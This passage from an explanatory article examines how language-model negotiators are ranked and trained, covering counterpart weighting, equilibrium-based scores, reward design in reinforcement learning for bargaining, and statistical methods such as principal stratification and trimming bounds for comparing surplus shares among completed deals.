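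Bergemann and colleagues give all five counterparts equal weight, which is simple, but adding a near-copy of one model can change the ranking. GPT-4.1 and Flash are tied as sellers at 54.5 percent. Adding a second copy of o3 to the buyers would put Flash ahead by 53.1 to 52.7 percent, while adding a second copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro instead would put GPT-4.1 ahead by 53.6 to 53.3. This matters in practice because companies often release several closely related models.

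A rating system can adjust for the strength of the opponents. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) describes a leaderboard of ten games, one of them a bargaining game over books, hats and basketballs, and ranks models with the Bradley–Terry method. This method gives each model a strength rating and assumes that

chance that A beats B = A's strength / (A's strength + B's strength)

Under Bradley–Terry, beating a strong opponent raises a model's rating more than beating a weak one. But the ratings don't reflect the size of a win, so keeping 51 percent of the surplus counts as much as keeping 90 percent. If no deal counts as a draw, a model that refused anything below half the surplus would never lose, however many profitable deals it gave up. Bradley–Terry ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring the surplus each model captures.

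Another approach is to account for which models people would choose. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had models divide a set of items that the two sides valued differently, with outside options and a penalty for delay. They then treated the choice of a model as a move in a larger "meta-game" and looked for its equilibria, in which no user would gain by switching models. Scoring a model against an equilibrium weights each counterpart by how often it appears there, so a counterpart that nobody would choose doesn't affect the score.

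In the Yale tournament, with captured surplus as the payoff, o3 was the best seller against every buyer. The best buyer against o3 was also o3. The only equilibrium is therefore that both sides use o3, and all the weight falls on it:

| Model | As buyer, equal weights | As buyer, against o3 only | As seller, equal weights | As seller, against o3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.1% | 32.1% | 73.4% | 67.2% |
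| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 28.5% | 66.2% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.4% | 20.6% | 45.3% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.9% | 19.0% | 54.5% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9% | 10.6% | 54.5% | 45.8% |

The order of the buyers stays the same, but every score falls by 10 to 15 points. Among the sellers, Flash moves ahead of GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost catches up with o3.

That last result shows that a small sampling error can completely change the weights this method produces, a weakness that equal weights don't have. When selling to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 1.3 points behind o3 itself, a gap small enough to be chance. If it had been slightly ahead, no single pair of models would be an equilibrium. The weights for judging buyers would change from 100 percent o3 to about 38 percent o3 and 62 percent Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the two models would tie for first place among buyers.

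Equilibrium weights do have an advantage when a tournament includes near-copies of a model. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) deals with zero-sum contests and, if there are several equilibria, selects the one that spreads the weight most evenly. Entering a model twice then splits its weight between the two copies and leaves every model's score unchanged.

Both sides in bargaining lose when they fail to agree, so it is not a contest of this kind. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the game of chicken to show that the guarantee can fail in such games. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In one equilibrium, each driver swerves with a probability of 11/12. In two others, one driver swerves while the other goes straight. The first is the most even, so the method selects it. But if "straight" is entered twice, a driver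 who always goes straight can divide that choice between the two copies. The one-sided equilibria then look more even, and the method switches to them. The paper proposes a different selection rule that avoids the problem in this example.

A company choosing a negotiator would probably do best to weight the results against each model by the share of its own suppliers that use that model. If most suppliers use GPT-4.1, results against o3 matter little, even if o3 is the better model. Researchers can't know these shares in advance, but they can publish the results for every pairing, as Bergemann and colleagues did, so that readers can apply their own weights.

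Even a full table of pairings leaves out competition among negotiators on the same side. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulates a freight market in which several carriers bargain with several shippers at once. A matching procedure then pairs carriers with shippers, so a carrier can agree on a price and still lose the load to a cheaper rival. One carrier program, trained only on isolated negotiations, found a match 62 percent of the time in a balanced market and 16 percent of the time when shippers were scarce.

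The same study, from November 2026, tested nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, small by current standards. They did significantly worse than the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 found a match only 2.5 percent of the time because its replies exceeded a 90-second limit on the researchers' single-GPU workstation. It might have scored much better on faster hardware, so this figure is a poor measure of how well the model bargains.

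## Training a model to bargain

Almost all the models discussed so far bargained without any special training for it. Bergemann and colleagues also used their environment to train two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The models first imitated examples of bargaining and then learned from a reward, and Bergemann and colleagues reported deal rate and surplus share after each stage. Imitation raised captured surplus in most cases, but the reward stage mostly undid the gain. Both models in the April 2026 study are far weaker than the best of December 2026, so the results are better evidence of what different training targets do than of how well a trained model can bargain.

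### Imitation, then reinforcement learning

To produce the examples, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, negotiate with a copy of itself. They split each negotiation, typically five to ten turns long, into one example per turn. Each example contains the instructions and the negotiation so far, followed by the turn to imitate. They removed R1's private reasoning from the earlier turns but kept it in the turn to imitate.

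In the second stage, each Qwen model bargained with GPT-4.1, playing buyer or seller at random. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes eight attempts at the same scenario and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − average of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. For example, suppose four attempts at selling the laptop end without a deal and earn 1.5 points each, while four end in a deal and earn 1.9 each. The average is 1.7 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the advantage is −1 for each attempt without a deal and +1 for each attempt with one.

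The reward combines the four scores mentioned earlier, each between 0 and 1:

reward = 0.5 × readability + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + utility

- Readability is the fraction of the model's messages that contain a valid block of commands.
- Execution is the fraction of those blocks that run without an error.
- Consistency depends on two checks, each worth half. A model fails one if it accepts a worse deal than one it rejected earlier, and the other if it proposes worse terms than the counterpart has already rejected.
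- Utility is the model's surplus share if there is a deal within its limit, and zero otherwise.

### Results at each stage

Bergemann and colleagues tested every version in 400 feasible and 400 infeasible scenarios per role, against both GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which the models had not met in training. Each cell below gives the deal rate, the surplus share and their product, captured surplus, in percent:

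| Model and role | Counterpart | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 70.0 / 22.4 / 15.7 | 86.3 / 40.8 / 35.2 | 69.8 / 20.4 / 14.2 |
| 8B buyer | o3-mini | 66.8 / 11.2 / 7.4 | 79.3 / 36.1 / 28.6 | 69.5 / 11.6 / 8.1 |
| 8B seller | GPT-4.1 | 80.0 / 32.5 / 26.0 | 70.3 / 60.6 / 42.5 | 78.3 / 31.7 / 24.8 |
| 8B seller | o3-mini | 70.3 / 24.8 / 17.4 | 56.5 / 64.8 / 36.6 | 68.5 / 26.1 / 17.9 |
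| 14B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 97.3 / 23.3 / 22.7 | 71.8 / 44.8 / 32.1 | 95.5 / 22.0 / 21.0 |
| 14B buyer | o3-mini | 95.3 / 13.0 / 12.3 | 64.3 / 36.8 / 23.7 | 93.5 / 13.0 / 12.2 |
| 14B seller | GPT-4.1 | 97.3 / 39.4 / 38.3 | 49.3 / 58.0 / 28.6 | 99.0 / 40.2 / 39.8 |
| 14B seller | o3-mini | 94.5 / 33.2 / 31.4 | 41.0 / 61.0 / 25.0 | 95.5 / 37.8 / 36.1 |

(For the untrained 8B buyer, the paper's text gives lower deal rates of 53.5 and 57.0 percent, but two of its tables agree on the figures used here.)

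Imitation raised the surplus share in all eight cases but lowered the deal rate in six. The deal rate fell most for the 14B seller. Against GPT-4.1, its share rose from 39.4 to 58.0 percent, but it closed half as many deals, so its captured surplus fell from 38.3 to 28.6 percent. To break even at the higher share, it needed to close about 66 percent of deals. GPT-4.1's captured surplus as the buyer fell much further, from 58.9 to 20.7 percent.

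The 14B buyer also closed fewer deals after imitation, but its captured surplus rose from 22.7 to 32.1 percent because its share nearly doubled. The 8B buyer improved both its deal rate and its surplus share. Before training, it often failed to reach a deal and got poor prices when it did, so the examples may have taught it basic competence as well as toughness.

Imitation helped buyers most when their limits were low. Against o3-mini, the 8B buyer's share rose from 1.8 to 31.5 percent in the fifth of scenarios with the lowest limits, and from 26.3 to 40.3 percent in the fifth with the highest. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that the model learned to scale its offers to the item rather than memorising prices. This is plausible because the improvement carried over to a counterpart it had not encountered in training.

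### Does the reward favour closing deals?

Reinforcement learning returned both measures almost exactly to their starting values. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which pushes the model to make a deal because a deal can earn utility points and walking away always earns none.

This explanation is incomplete, because a model that settles for less also earns less. On feasible scenarios, the average utility score equals captured surplus, apart from a small difference for limit violations. Captured surplus already balances deal rate against surplus share, so maximising it should not make a model close deals too readily. After reinforcement learning, the 14B buyer kept 22.0 percent of the surplus in its deals with GPT-4.1. Even if it had reached a deal in every negotiation at that share, it would have captured only 22.0 percent of the surplus, compared with 32.1 percent after imitation.

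The 14B model played both roles, however, and its gains as a seller offset its losses as a buyer. Its captured surplus against GPT-4.1, averaged over the two roles, was 30.4 percent both before and after reinforcement learning. The model could therefore have learned to concede in both roles because conceding raised its surplus as a seller, even though it lowered its surplus as a buyer.

The explanation fits the 8B model less well. Its captured surplus, averaged over the two roles, fell from 38.9 to 19.5 percent, which roughly halved the utility part of its reward. Its deal rate as a buyer also fell, from 86.3 percent after imitation to 69.8 percent, although a push to close deals should have raised it.

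### Other possible explanations

The other three scores could be responsible, because together they are worth up to 1.5 of the 2.5 points. The 8B model loses about 0.13 points per negotiation by capturing less surplus, if 65 percent of scenarios are feasible. A small improvement in readability, execution and consistency would make up for that. A model that accepts or quits early has fewer chances to send a faulty command and is less likely to fail the consistency checks. For example, if the laptop buyer rejects $1,150 and later accepts $1,180, it loses 0.25 points, but it loses nothing if it accepts $1,180 immediately. Quitting early also protects these scores, which would explain why the 8B buyer closed fewer deals. But Bergemann and colleagues don't report the three scores by training stage, so it is unclear whether the scores improved.

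Another possible cause is that negotiations that outgrew the model's context received a total reward of zero, while an ordinary decision to quit could earn 1.5 points. The researchers designed the replacement text so that the overlong negotiations would barely change the model directly. This works only if zero is close to the group's average reward, which is doubtful when readable negotiations earn so much without a deal. But few negotiations grew that long, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

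The training method doesn't maximise the average reward exactly, either. If the four laptop deals in the earlier example had earned 1.54 points instead of 1.9, the advantages would still have been −1 and +1. A scenario where the attempts' rewards barely differ therefore has as much influence as one where they differ a lot. In infeasible scenarios, where utility is always zero, the differences in reward come entirely from the other three scores.

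The length of a negotiation also affects training. The version of GRPO in this experiment averages over the text of each attempt, so it reinforces each word of a short successful negotiation more strongly than each word of a long one. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), which trains models to resolve conflicts between values rather than bargain over prices, avoids this bias by dividing by the total amount of text. This doesn't show that length bias caused the Qwen results, but that possibility would be easy to test.

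After reinforcement learning, the results returned suspiciously close to the untrained model's. All eight deal rates were within three points of the untrained model's, seven of the eight surplus shares were within about two, and even the pattern across price levels returned. The training penalised moving away from the imitation-trained model, which should have made this return less likely. Bergemann and colleagues also report violation rates above 30 percent early in reinforcement learning, although the imitation-trained models almost never violated their limits in the final tests. A technical error, such as starting from the wrong version of the model, could produce results like these, but there is no direct evidence of one. Testing versions saved at several points during training would help settle the question.

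### No penalty for a losing deal

The reward has a more obvious flaw in infeasible scenarios. In the infeasible laptop case, the seller's utility score is zero whether it quits or sells for $800, a loss of $300. If the other three parts of the reward are also equal, both attempts get the same total, so comparing them doesn't train the model to refuse the sale.

Accepting often earns something in feasible scenarios. A model that can't tell feasible scenarios from infeasible ones may therefore learn to accept in both, even when accepting loses money.

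The 8B seller's results fit this account. Against o3-mini, it sold at a loss in 16 of 400 infeasible scenarios (4.0 percent) before training, 1 (0.25 percent) after imitation and 26 (6.5 percent) after reinforcement learning. The increase from 1 to 26 is too large to be chance, but the difference between 16 and 26 could be. Against GPT-4.1, the rates at the same stages were 4.0, 0.5 and 4.0 percent.

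The 14B seller had the same reward, and its rate of loss-making sales never exceeded 0.25 percent, so the missing penalty doesn't make such sales inevitable. Without the penalty, the model has to rely on what it has already learned to avoid them. Bergemann and colleagues recommend an explicit penalty for future training.

### A reward with a penalty

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used such a penalty. In April 2026 they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer, without an imitation stage. With b as the buyer's limit, s as the seller's and p as the price, a deal earns

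reward = (b − p) / |b − s|, restricted to the range from −1 to 1

The buyer's reward is zero if there is no deal. In a feasible scenario with a price between the two limits, the formula equals the buyer's surplus share. In an infeasible scenario, the formula gives the buyer a negative reward for any deal. That reward is always −1 because the software prevents the seller from selling below its own limit, s. If the buyer proposes a price above its own limit or breaks the required format, the negotiation ends immediately, also with a reward of −1.

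Liu and colleagues tested the buyer on 128 new products, four times each, with the untrained version of the same model as the seller:

| Buyer | Deal rate | Surplus share | Captured surplus | Offers above own limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 73.4% | 23.9% | 17.6% | 10.35% |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 92.0% | 83.9% | 77.1% | 0.10% |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 91.8% | 43.8% | 40.2% | 0.00% |

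Training raised both measures here, even though failing to reach a deal earned zero, as in the utility part of the Yale reward. The buyer also didn't become too eager to close. It first learned to open with very low offers, and its deal rate fell to its lowest point between the 12th and 20th updates. It then raised its opening offers, and the deal rate recovered to about 90 percent. Later its offers fell again without many more failures, which Liu and colleagues attribute to better persuasion.

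This is good evidence that a reward based on surplus share, with zero if there is no deal, doesn't necessarily teach a model to accept a small share of the surplus. It doesn't show what went wrong with the smaller Qwen models, because the two experiments also differed in model size, counterpart, role and training settings.

The 83.9 percent share also partly reflects a weak seller. When GPT-5.4 with high reasoning was the seller, the trained buyer reached a deal in 75.0 percent of negotiations and had an average reward of 0.408. GPT-5.4 as the buyer reached a deal in 91.4 percent but had an average reward of only 0.182. The published surplus shares for these two buyers equal their rewards, even though some negotiations failed and a failure counts as zero. The shares are therefore probably averages over all negotiations, and multiplying them by the deal rate would count the failures twice.

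*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) applies a similar approach to a seller who negotiates with several buyers at once. This is a different problem because the seller must also choose which buyers to send its limited number of messages to.

### Penalising failure as well

A designer can also make failure cost something. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers in October 2026. The parties negotiate seven to ten contract terms, and the seller's utility runs from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best. This is not a surplus share, since the two sides' utilities can add up to more than 1. No deal earns −0.3, which gives an average score of

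score = deal rate × utility in completed deals − 0.3 × (1 − deal rate)

The actual training reward also subtracts small amounts for unreadable turns and long negotiations.

A penalty like this can reverse a ranking. In the earlier laptop example, buyer A closes ten deals at a 40 percent share and scores 0.40. Buyer B closes seven at 60 percent and would score 0.42 without the penalty, but its three failures lower that to 0.33. The penalty makes sense if a failed deal costs the company that much, but otherwise it trains the model to concede too much.

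Tabacof and Joglekar tested each seller in 1,152 negotiations with two buyers absent from training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra:

| Gemma 4 seller | Deal rate | Utility in completed deals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B, untrained | 93.9% | 0.469 | 0.422 |
| 2.3B, standard learning rate | 90.9% | 0.496 | 0.424 |
| 2.3B, triple rate | 94.8% | 0.501 | 0.460 |
| 2.3B, ten times the rate | 87.6% | 0.582 | 0.473 |
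| 12B, untrained | 100.0% | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| 12B, standard learning rate | 99.8% | 0.590 | 0.588 |
| 31B, untrained | 100.0% | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| 31B, standard learning rate | 100.0% | 0.620 | 0.620 |

At the standard learning rate, the smallest seller got better terms but closed fewer deals, the opposite of most of the Qwen models. This is unexpected, because a penalty for failure should favour closing even more strongly than a reward of zero. Tripling the learning rate improved both its terms and its deal rate, so the apparent trade-off depended on the training settings as well as the reward. The researchers trained each version only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

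The version trained with the highest learning rate has the best score of the 2.3B sellers, but it improved against only one buyer. Its score rose by 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra and fell by 0.012 against Claude Sonnet 5, and the fall is small enough to be chance. Both buyers in training were also GPT models. The seller began more than half of its turns with "I appreciate", and in most turns it left fragments of its commands in the message to the buyer.

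At the standard rate, the buyers lost about 90 percent of what the larger sellers (12B and 31B) gained, and the two sides' total did not change detectably. At the triple rate, the buyers lost only about half as much as these sellers gained, and the total rose.

### Adding closeness to the buyer's wishes

Some training targets combine surplus with other aims. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) defines a score for buyers, MERIT, as the sum of three numbers with nearly equal weights: the buyer's surplus share, the fraction of the gap between the seller's opening price and cost that the buyer has won, and the similarity between the item bought and the item wanted. The weights come from people's choices between pairs of negotiations, and the score predicts those choices better than profit alone does.

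As a training target, MERIT would favour closing a deal much more than captured surplus does. Suppose the laptop seller opens at $1,400 and the buyer pays its full limit of $1,200. The buyer's surplus share is zero, but it gets 1.46 of 3 possible points for moving the price and obtaining the right item. At $1,050 it would get 2.23. If failure scores zero, an even chance of a deal at $1,050 averages about 1.11 points, so a certain deal at $1,200 scores higher despite giving the buyer no surplus. Oh and colleagues report higher deal rates from using MERIT in prompts and training, but when the target favours closing this strongly, a higher deal rate alone is weak evidence of better bargaining.

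## Comparing surplus only among completed deals

A higher surplus share can be weak evidence too. It is an average over completed deals, and a model's behaviour affects which deals it completes. A model can therefore raise its share by not completing deals that would have lowered it, without getting a better price in any deal.

Suppose two buyers, X and Y, face the same ten feasible scenarios, five with a surplus of $300 and five with a surplus of $60. Y closes all ten. It keeps 60 percent of the surplus in the $300 scenarios and 30 percent in the $60 scenarios, so its surplus share is 45 percent. X bargains exactly as Y does in the $300 scenarios but quits the $60 ones. Its surplus share is 60 percent, although it never gets a better price than Y, and it earns $900 in total compared with Y's $990.

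X could even be the worse bargainer. If it kept only 50 percent of the surplus in the wide zones, it would pay more than Y in every deal it closed, yet its surplus share among completed deals would still be higher, at 50 percent to Y's 45.

In practice, the failures are unlikely to be random. Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023), in *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses*, had people negotiate with an assistant who followed fixed patterns of concessions. Small concessions made failure more likely, mainly because they left less value for the other side. Models may react differently from people, but they too have less reason to accept a worse offer. A tough negotiator therefore tends to change both its prices and which deals it completes.

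### Four groups of scenarios

A fair comparison of prices needs scenarios in which both buyers agreed on one. For any two negotiators, each scenario falls into one of four groups:

| Group | Scenarios | X's surplus share | Y's surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both close | 5 wide | 60% | 60% |
| Only Y closes | 5 narrow | no price | 30% |
| Only X closes | none | – | – |
| Neither closes | none | – | – |

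Prices can be compared only in scenarios where both X and Y close a deal, and there the prices are the same. X's whole lead comes from the five narrow scenarios, which lower Y's average but are left out of X's because X closed no deals in them.

Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced this kind of grouping in 2002 and called it principal stratification. A scenario's group depends on what both negotiators would do, so it stays the same whichever of them bargains, while the set of completed deals changes with the negotiator.

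Medical researchers have the same problem when patients die before their outcomes are measured. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, gives the example of a new drug that keeps some very ill patients alive. Their low quality-of-life scores count only in the treated group's average, so a helpful drug can appear to make life worse. Junni Zhang and Rubin dealt with this by comparing outcomes only among patients who would survive with or without the treatment. *Estimating the palliative effect of percutaneous endoscopic gastrostomy in an observational registry*, a study of feeding tubes, calls the difference within this group the survivor average causal effect. The equivalent in bargaining is the average difference in surplus share over the scenarios in which both of the negotiators being compared reach a deal.

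A doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient, so nobody can observe directly which group a patient belongs to. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* therefore objects that the result applies to an unknown set of people, possibly very few, and depends on assumptions that no real experiment could disprove. Bargaining tests have an advantage because researchers can give both models the same scenario and see whether each closes it. The set of scenarios that both models close can still be small, and could even be empty if each model closes only half.

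### A known payoff and an undefined price

A failed negotiation has no price to estimate, but its payoff is known exactly, and in most of these tests it is zero for both sides. This differs from missing data in a survey, where a person who refuses to state their income still has one and a statistician can try to estimate it.

This makes bargaining easier to score than the drug trial, where death has no obvious place on a scale of quality of life. Captured surplus, the product of deal rate and surplus share, counts each failure at its known value of zero, without requiring guesses about prices. It is 30 percent for X and 45 percent for Y, which correctly ranks Y above X.

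Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast in the commercial version of their test, published in May 2026. The weakest negotiators had similar average profit margins on the deals they closed, about 26 percent, but their regret, which also counts profit missed by walking away, differed by tens of percentage points.

Captured surplus can't show whether a negotiator got better prices, because it depends on both prices and the number of deals. A company choosing between X and Y can usually ignore this, since it will face the narrow scenarios as well as the wide ones. But a researcher who wants to know whether training made a model bargain harder needs to compare prices.

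### Bounds from trimming

Economists have a similar difficulty with wages. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2009) studies the Job Corps, a large US job training programme. Researchers can observe wage rates only for people with jobs, and the training may affect who gets one. The employed people in the two groups may therefore differ even when people are randomly assigned to the programme.

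Lee solves this by calculating the highest and lowest values the effect could have. To apply this method to X and Y, we must assume that X never closes a deal that Y would miss. Both buyers then close X's five deals, and Y closes five extra ones. If we know the shares in Y's ten deals but not which five are extra, we can still find the limits of Y's average in the scenarios that both close. Removing the five lowest shares leaves an average of 60 percent, and removing the five highest leaves 30 percent. Since X's average is 60 percent, its true advantage is between 0 and 30 percentage points. The correct answer, zero, is at one end of this range.

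Monotonicity is the assumption that one option never loses a case that the other would keep. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* assumes monotonicity for telecare, which is meant to help patients and so seems unlikely to cause deaths. The assumption is less safe in bargaining, because a model that is tougher on average may still close some deals that a softer one loses. Researchers with the full records can check whether this happens.

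Lee's bounds for the Job Corps suggested that the program raised wages as well as employment. Bounds can settle a question in this way, but they are often too wide to do so.

### Did the 14B model get better prices?

When Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B by imitation, its surplus share as a seller facing GPT-4.1 rose from 39.4 to 58.0 percent, but the number of deals it closed in the same 400 feasible scenarios fell from 389 to 197.

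The untrained seller missed only 11 scenarios, so both versions must have closed at least 186 of the trained seller's 197. Suppose first that the untrained seller closed all 197. The published averages don't include its share in those particular scenarios, but they do limit what it could have been. The untrained seller's average would be highest if it had gained nothing in its other 192 deals:

highest possible share before training = (389 × 39.4%) / 197 = 77.8%

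At the other extreme, all of the untrained seller's gains could have come from those 192 deals, which would make its average on the other 197 zero. The trained seller's 58.0 percent is well inside this range of 0 to 78 percent, so the untrained seller might have done better in the same scenarios, and the averages alone don't prove that training led to better prices.

The upper end is implausible because it requires the untrained seller to have earned nothing from nearly half of its deals. But less extreme assumptions don't settle the question either. If the seller's share had always been between 20 and 60 percent, its average on the 197 could still have been as high as 58.3 percent. The individual results would give a much better answer than any of these bounds.

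For the same model as a buyer, however, the averages are enough:

| 14B role and counterpart | Deals before | Deals after | Share before | Share after | Highest possible share before, on the later deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, GPT-4.1 | 389 | 197 | 39.4% | 58.0% | 77.8% |
| Seller, o3-mini | 378 | 164 | 33.2% | 61.0% | 76.6% |
| Buyer, GPT-4.1 | 389 | 287 | 23.3% | 44.8% | 31.6% |
| Buyer, o3-mini | 381 | 257 | 13.0% | 36.8% | 19.2% |

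The untrained buyer kept so little surplus in total that no selection of its deals could average 44.8 or 36.8 percent. The last column assumes that the untrained buyer closed every deal the trained buyer closed, though it may have missed a few. Even in the least favourable case, the trained buyer's share was at least nine percentage points higher in the scenarios both closed. Imitation therefore got the buyer better prices in these tests, and the doubt applies only to the seller.

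The bounds are much narrower when two models have similar deal rates. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 both closed more than 95 percent of deals. If Claude closed every deal that GLM closed, its average on those deals was between 68.6 and 73.0 percent. This range is about four points wide but includes GLM's average of 72.1 percent, so the averages don't show which model got better prices in the scenarios they both closed.

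### Gains at every price level

Bergemann and colleagues also report the results by the seller's reservation price, with 80 scenarios in each fifth. These are the figures for the 14B seller facing GPT-4.1:

| Seller's reservation price | Deals before | Deals after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 77 | 39 | 42.8% | 64.2% |
| Second fifth | 78 | 45 | 38.4% | 51.4% |
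| Middle fifth | 78 | 36 | 39.0% | 58.1% |
| Fourth fifth | 79 | 28 | 37.0% | 63.1% |
| Highest fifth | 77 | 49 | 40.0% | 56.0% |

The seller's share rose by at least 13 points in every fifth. These increases would be close to zero if the trained seller had only shifted its deals towards price levels where the untrained seller already did well. Weighting the untrained seller's share in each fifth by the trained seller's number of deals there gives an average of 39.6 percent, so this shift accounts for 0.2 points of the 18.6-point overall increase.

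Selection within each fifth could still matter, because the width of the zone also depends on the buyer's reservation price. In the lowest fifth, for example, the untrained seller's average on the 39 later deals could have been as high as 84.5 percent. Sorting the scenarios by surplus would be a better check.

The selection may also have lowered the trained seller's measured share. Suppose the laptop seller, with a limit of $900, always sells for $1,050. It keeps 75 percent of the surplus with a buyer whose limit is $1,100, but only 37.5 percent with one whose limit is $1,300. A tougher seller probably loses deals with low-limit buyers first, and a seller's share tends to be highest in those deals. The results for the untrained 14B buyer fit this pattern. GPT-4.1 as the seller kept about 81 percent of the surplus when the buyer's limit was in the lowest fifth and 66 percent when it was in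 the highest.

If this also happened to the trained seller, the 18.6-point increase understates how much its prices improved. This possibility and the gains in every fifth make better prices the most likely explanation, though the averages don't prove it.

### Paired comparisons and repeated runs

If researchers had the result of every negotiation, they could compare the two versions directly instead of using bounds. For each scenario in which both versions closed a deal, they would subtract one version's surplus share from the other's, then average the differences. For X and Y, the average is exactly zero. The data for the 14B models must already exist, since both versions faced the same 400 scenarios.

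A paired comparison leaves out the scenarios that only one model closed, so it can't replace captured surplus. It is also awkward for ranking many models, because each pair has its own set of shared deals. Model A could beat B on one set, B beat C on another, and C beat A on a third. Using only the scenarios that every model closed would avoid this, but a single model that closed few deals would then remove most of the scenarios from the comparison.

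Language models also behave differently from run to run, so a single negotiation may put a scenario in the wrong group. Suppose two identical models each have a 50 percent chance of closing a deal in any scenario. After one run each, about a quarter of the scenarios will fall into each of the four groups, as if the models had different abilities. Running every scenario several times gives an estimate of how likely each model is to close a deal in it.

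Repeated runs don't remove all of the selection, however. A seller might open at $1,200 in some runs and reach a deal, but open at $1,400 in others and fail to reach one. Its average price in that scenario would then include only the runs where it opened lower. Repetition is also expensive, because ten runs of the Yale tournament would take 150,000 negotiations.

For a precise average, new scenarios are usually a better use of the money. With N scenarios and m runs of each, the standard error of captured surplus, its typical random error, is

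standard error = √((B + W/m) / N)

where B is the variance between scenarios and W is the variance between runs of the same scenario. If both standard deviations are 20 points, 400 scenarios with one run each give a standard error of 1.4 points. Running each scenario ten times lowers it to 1.0, while 4,000 different scenarios, for the same number of negotiations, lower it to 0.4.

### Margins of error

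A margin of error accounts for chance but not for the selection introduced by comparing only completed deals. If X and Y each bargained in a million scenarios of the same two kinds, the margins would shrink almost to zero, and X would still lead by 60 to 45.

The 14B seller's results show the difference. For a deal rate r in n scenarios, the 95 percent margin is about

margin = 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n)

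This gives the trained seller a deal rate of 49.3 ± 4.9 percent. In the fourth quintile, where it closed 28 of 80 scenarios, the margin of error is more than ten percentage points. Bergemann and colleagues warn that results from samples this small indicate a direction but not a precise estimate.

The spread of individual surplus shares is unpublished, but a share between 0 and 1 with an average of a can't have a standard deviation above √(a × (1 − a)). The margin of error is therefore at most 6.9 points for the trained seller's share and 4.9 for the untrained seller's. These add up to 11.8 points, less than the 18.6-point increase, so the increase in the average is very unlikely to be due to chance. The remaining doubt is about which deals the average includes.

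When two models face the same scenarios, the margin for the difference between them is usually smaller than their separate margins suggest. If the results have standard deviations S1 and S2 and a correlation of c, then

variance of the difference = S1² + S2² − 2 × c × S1 × S2

With standard deviations of 25 points, a correlation of 0.6 and 400 scenarios, the standard error of the difference is 1.1 points, compared with 1.8 if the two sets of results are treated as unrelated. The smaller error matters for close results such as the near-tie between Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 on captured surplus. Both models faced the same scenarios, so a paired analysis might separate them where their individual margins of error can't.

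Resampling accounts for all of this without formulas. A program draws 400 scenarios at random from the original 400, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates every measure, repeats the process thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95 percent of the results.

Each resampling draw has to keep all the results from one scenario together. The 25 pairings in the Yale tournament produced 10,000 feasible negotiations from only 400 scenarios, and an unusually easy set of items would affect every pairing. Treating the 10,000 results as independent would make an average over several pairings look more precise than it is. Resampling can't show how the results would differ if the researchers changed the instructions or trained the model again, because the original data contain only one version of each.

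### Failed negotiations in research on people

Researchers who study human negotiators call a failure to agree an impasse, and they have never settled on one way to count it. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022), in *Negotiation Impasses*, examined 1,015 studies. In 585 of them, the results section didn't mention impasses. Another 98 excluded impasses from the analysis, 10 treated them as missing data and 61 replaced them with another value. The replacement was most often what the negotiator could get elsewhere (19 studies) or zero (16), but some studies used the lowest possible or lowest observed score, and two used a midpoint. In an older count of 34 studies, 15 had used the midpoint.

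The choice can completely change a comparison. Applied to X's five failures, these methods give:

| Treatment of X's failures | X's average | Y's average |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 60% | 45% |
| Midpoint, an equal split | 55% | 45% |
| Lowest share in any deal | 45% | 45% |
| Value of the outside option, zero | 30% | 45% |

X wins, ties or loses depending on how the method handles negotiations that end without a deal. Assigning them the lowest observed share produces a tie here, but it treats no deal as a poor deal. Mertes and colleagues argue that an impasse is a different kind of outcome because no exchange takes place.

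*An evaluation of dependent variables in experimental negotiation studies* (Tripp and Sondak, 1992) gives the best-known advice on scoring an impasse. According to Schweinsberg and colleagues, Tripp and Sondak recommended replacing an impasse with the value of the negotiator's alternative or with the reservation price, if the instructions provide one, and otherwise treating it as missing. Tests of language models almost always provide a reservation price, and a deal at that price gains the negotiator nothing, so following the advice means counting a failed negotiation as zero, as captured surplus does. Few researchers have followed it. Schweinsberg and colleagues found 19 studies that applied the first rule and 10 that applied the second.

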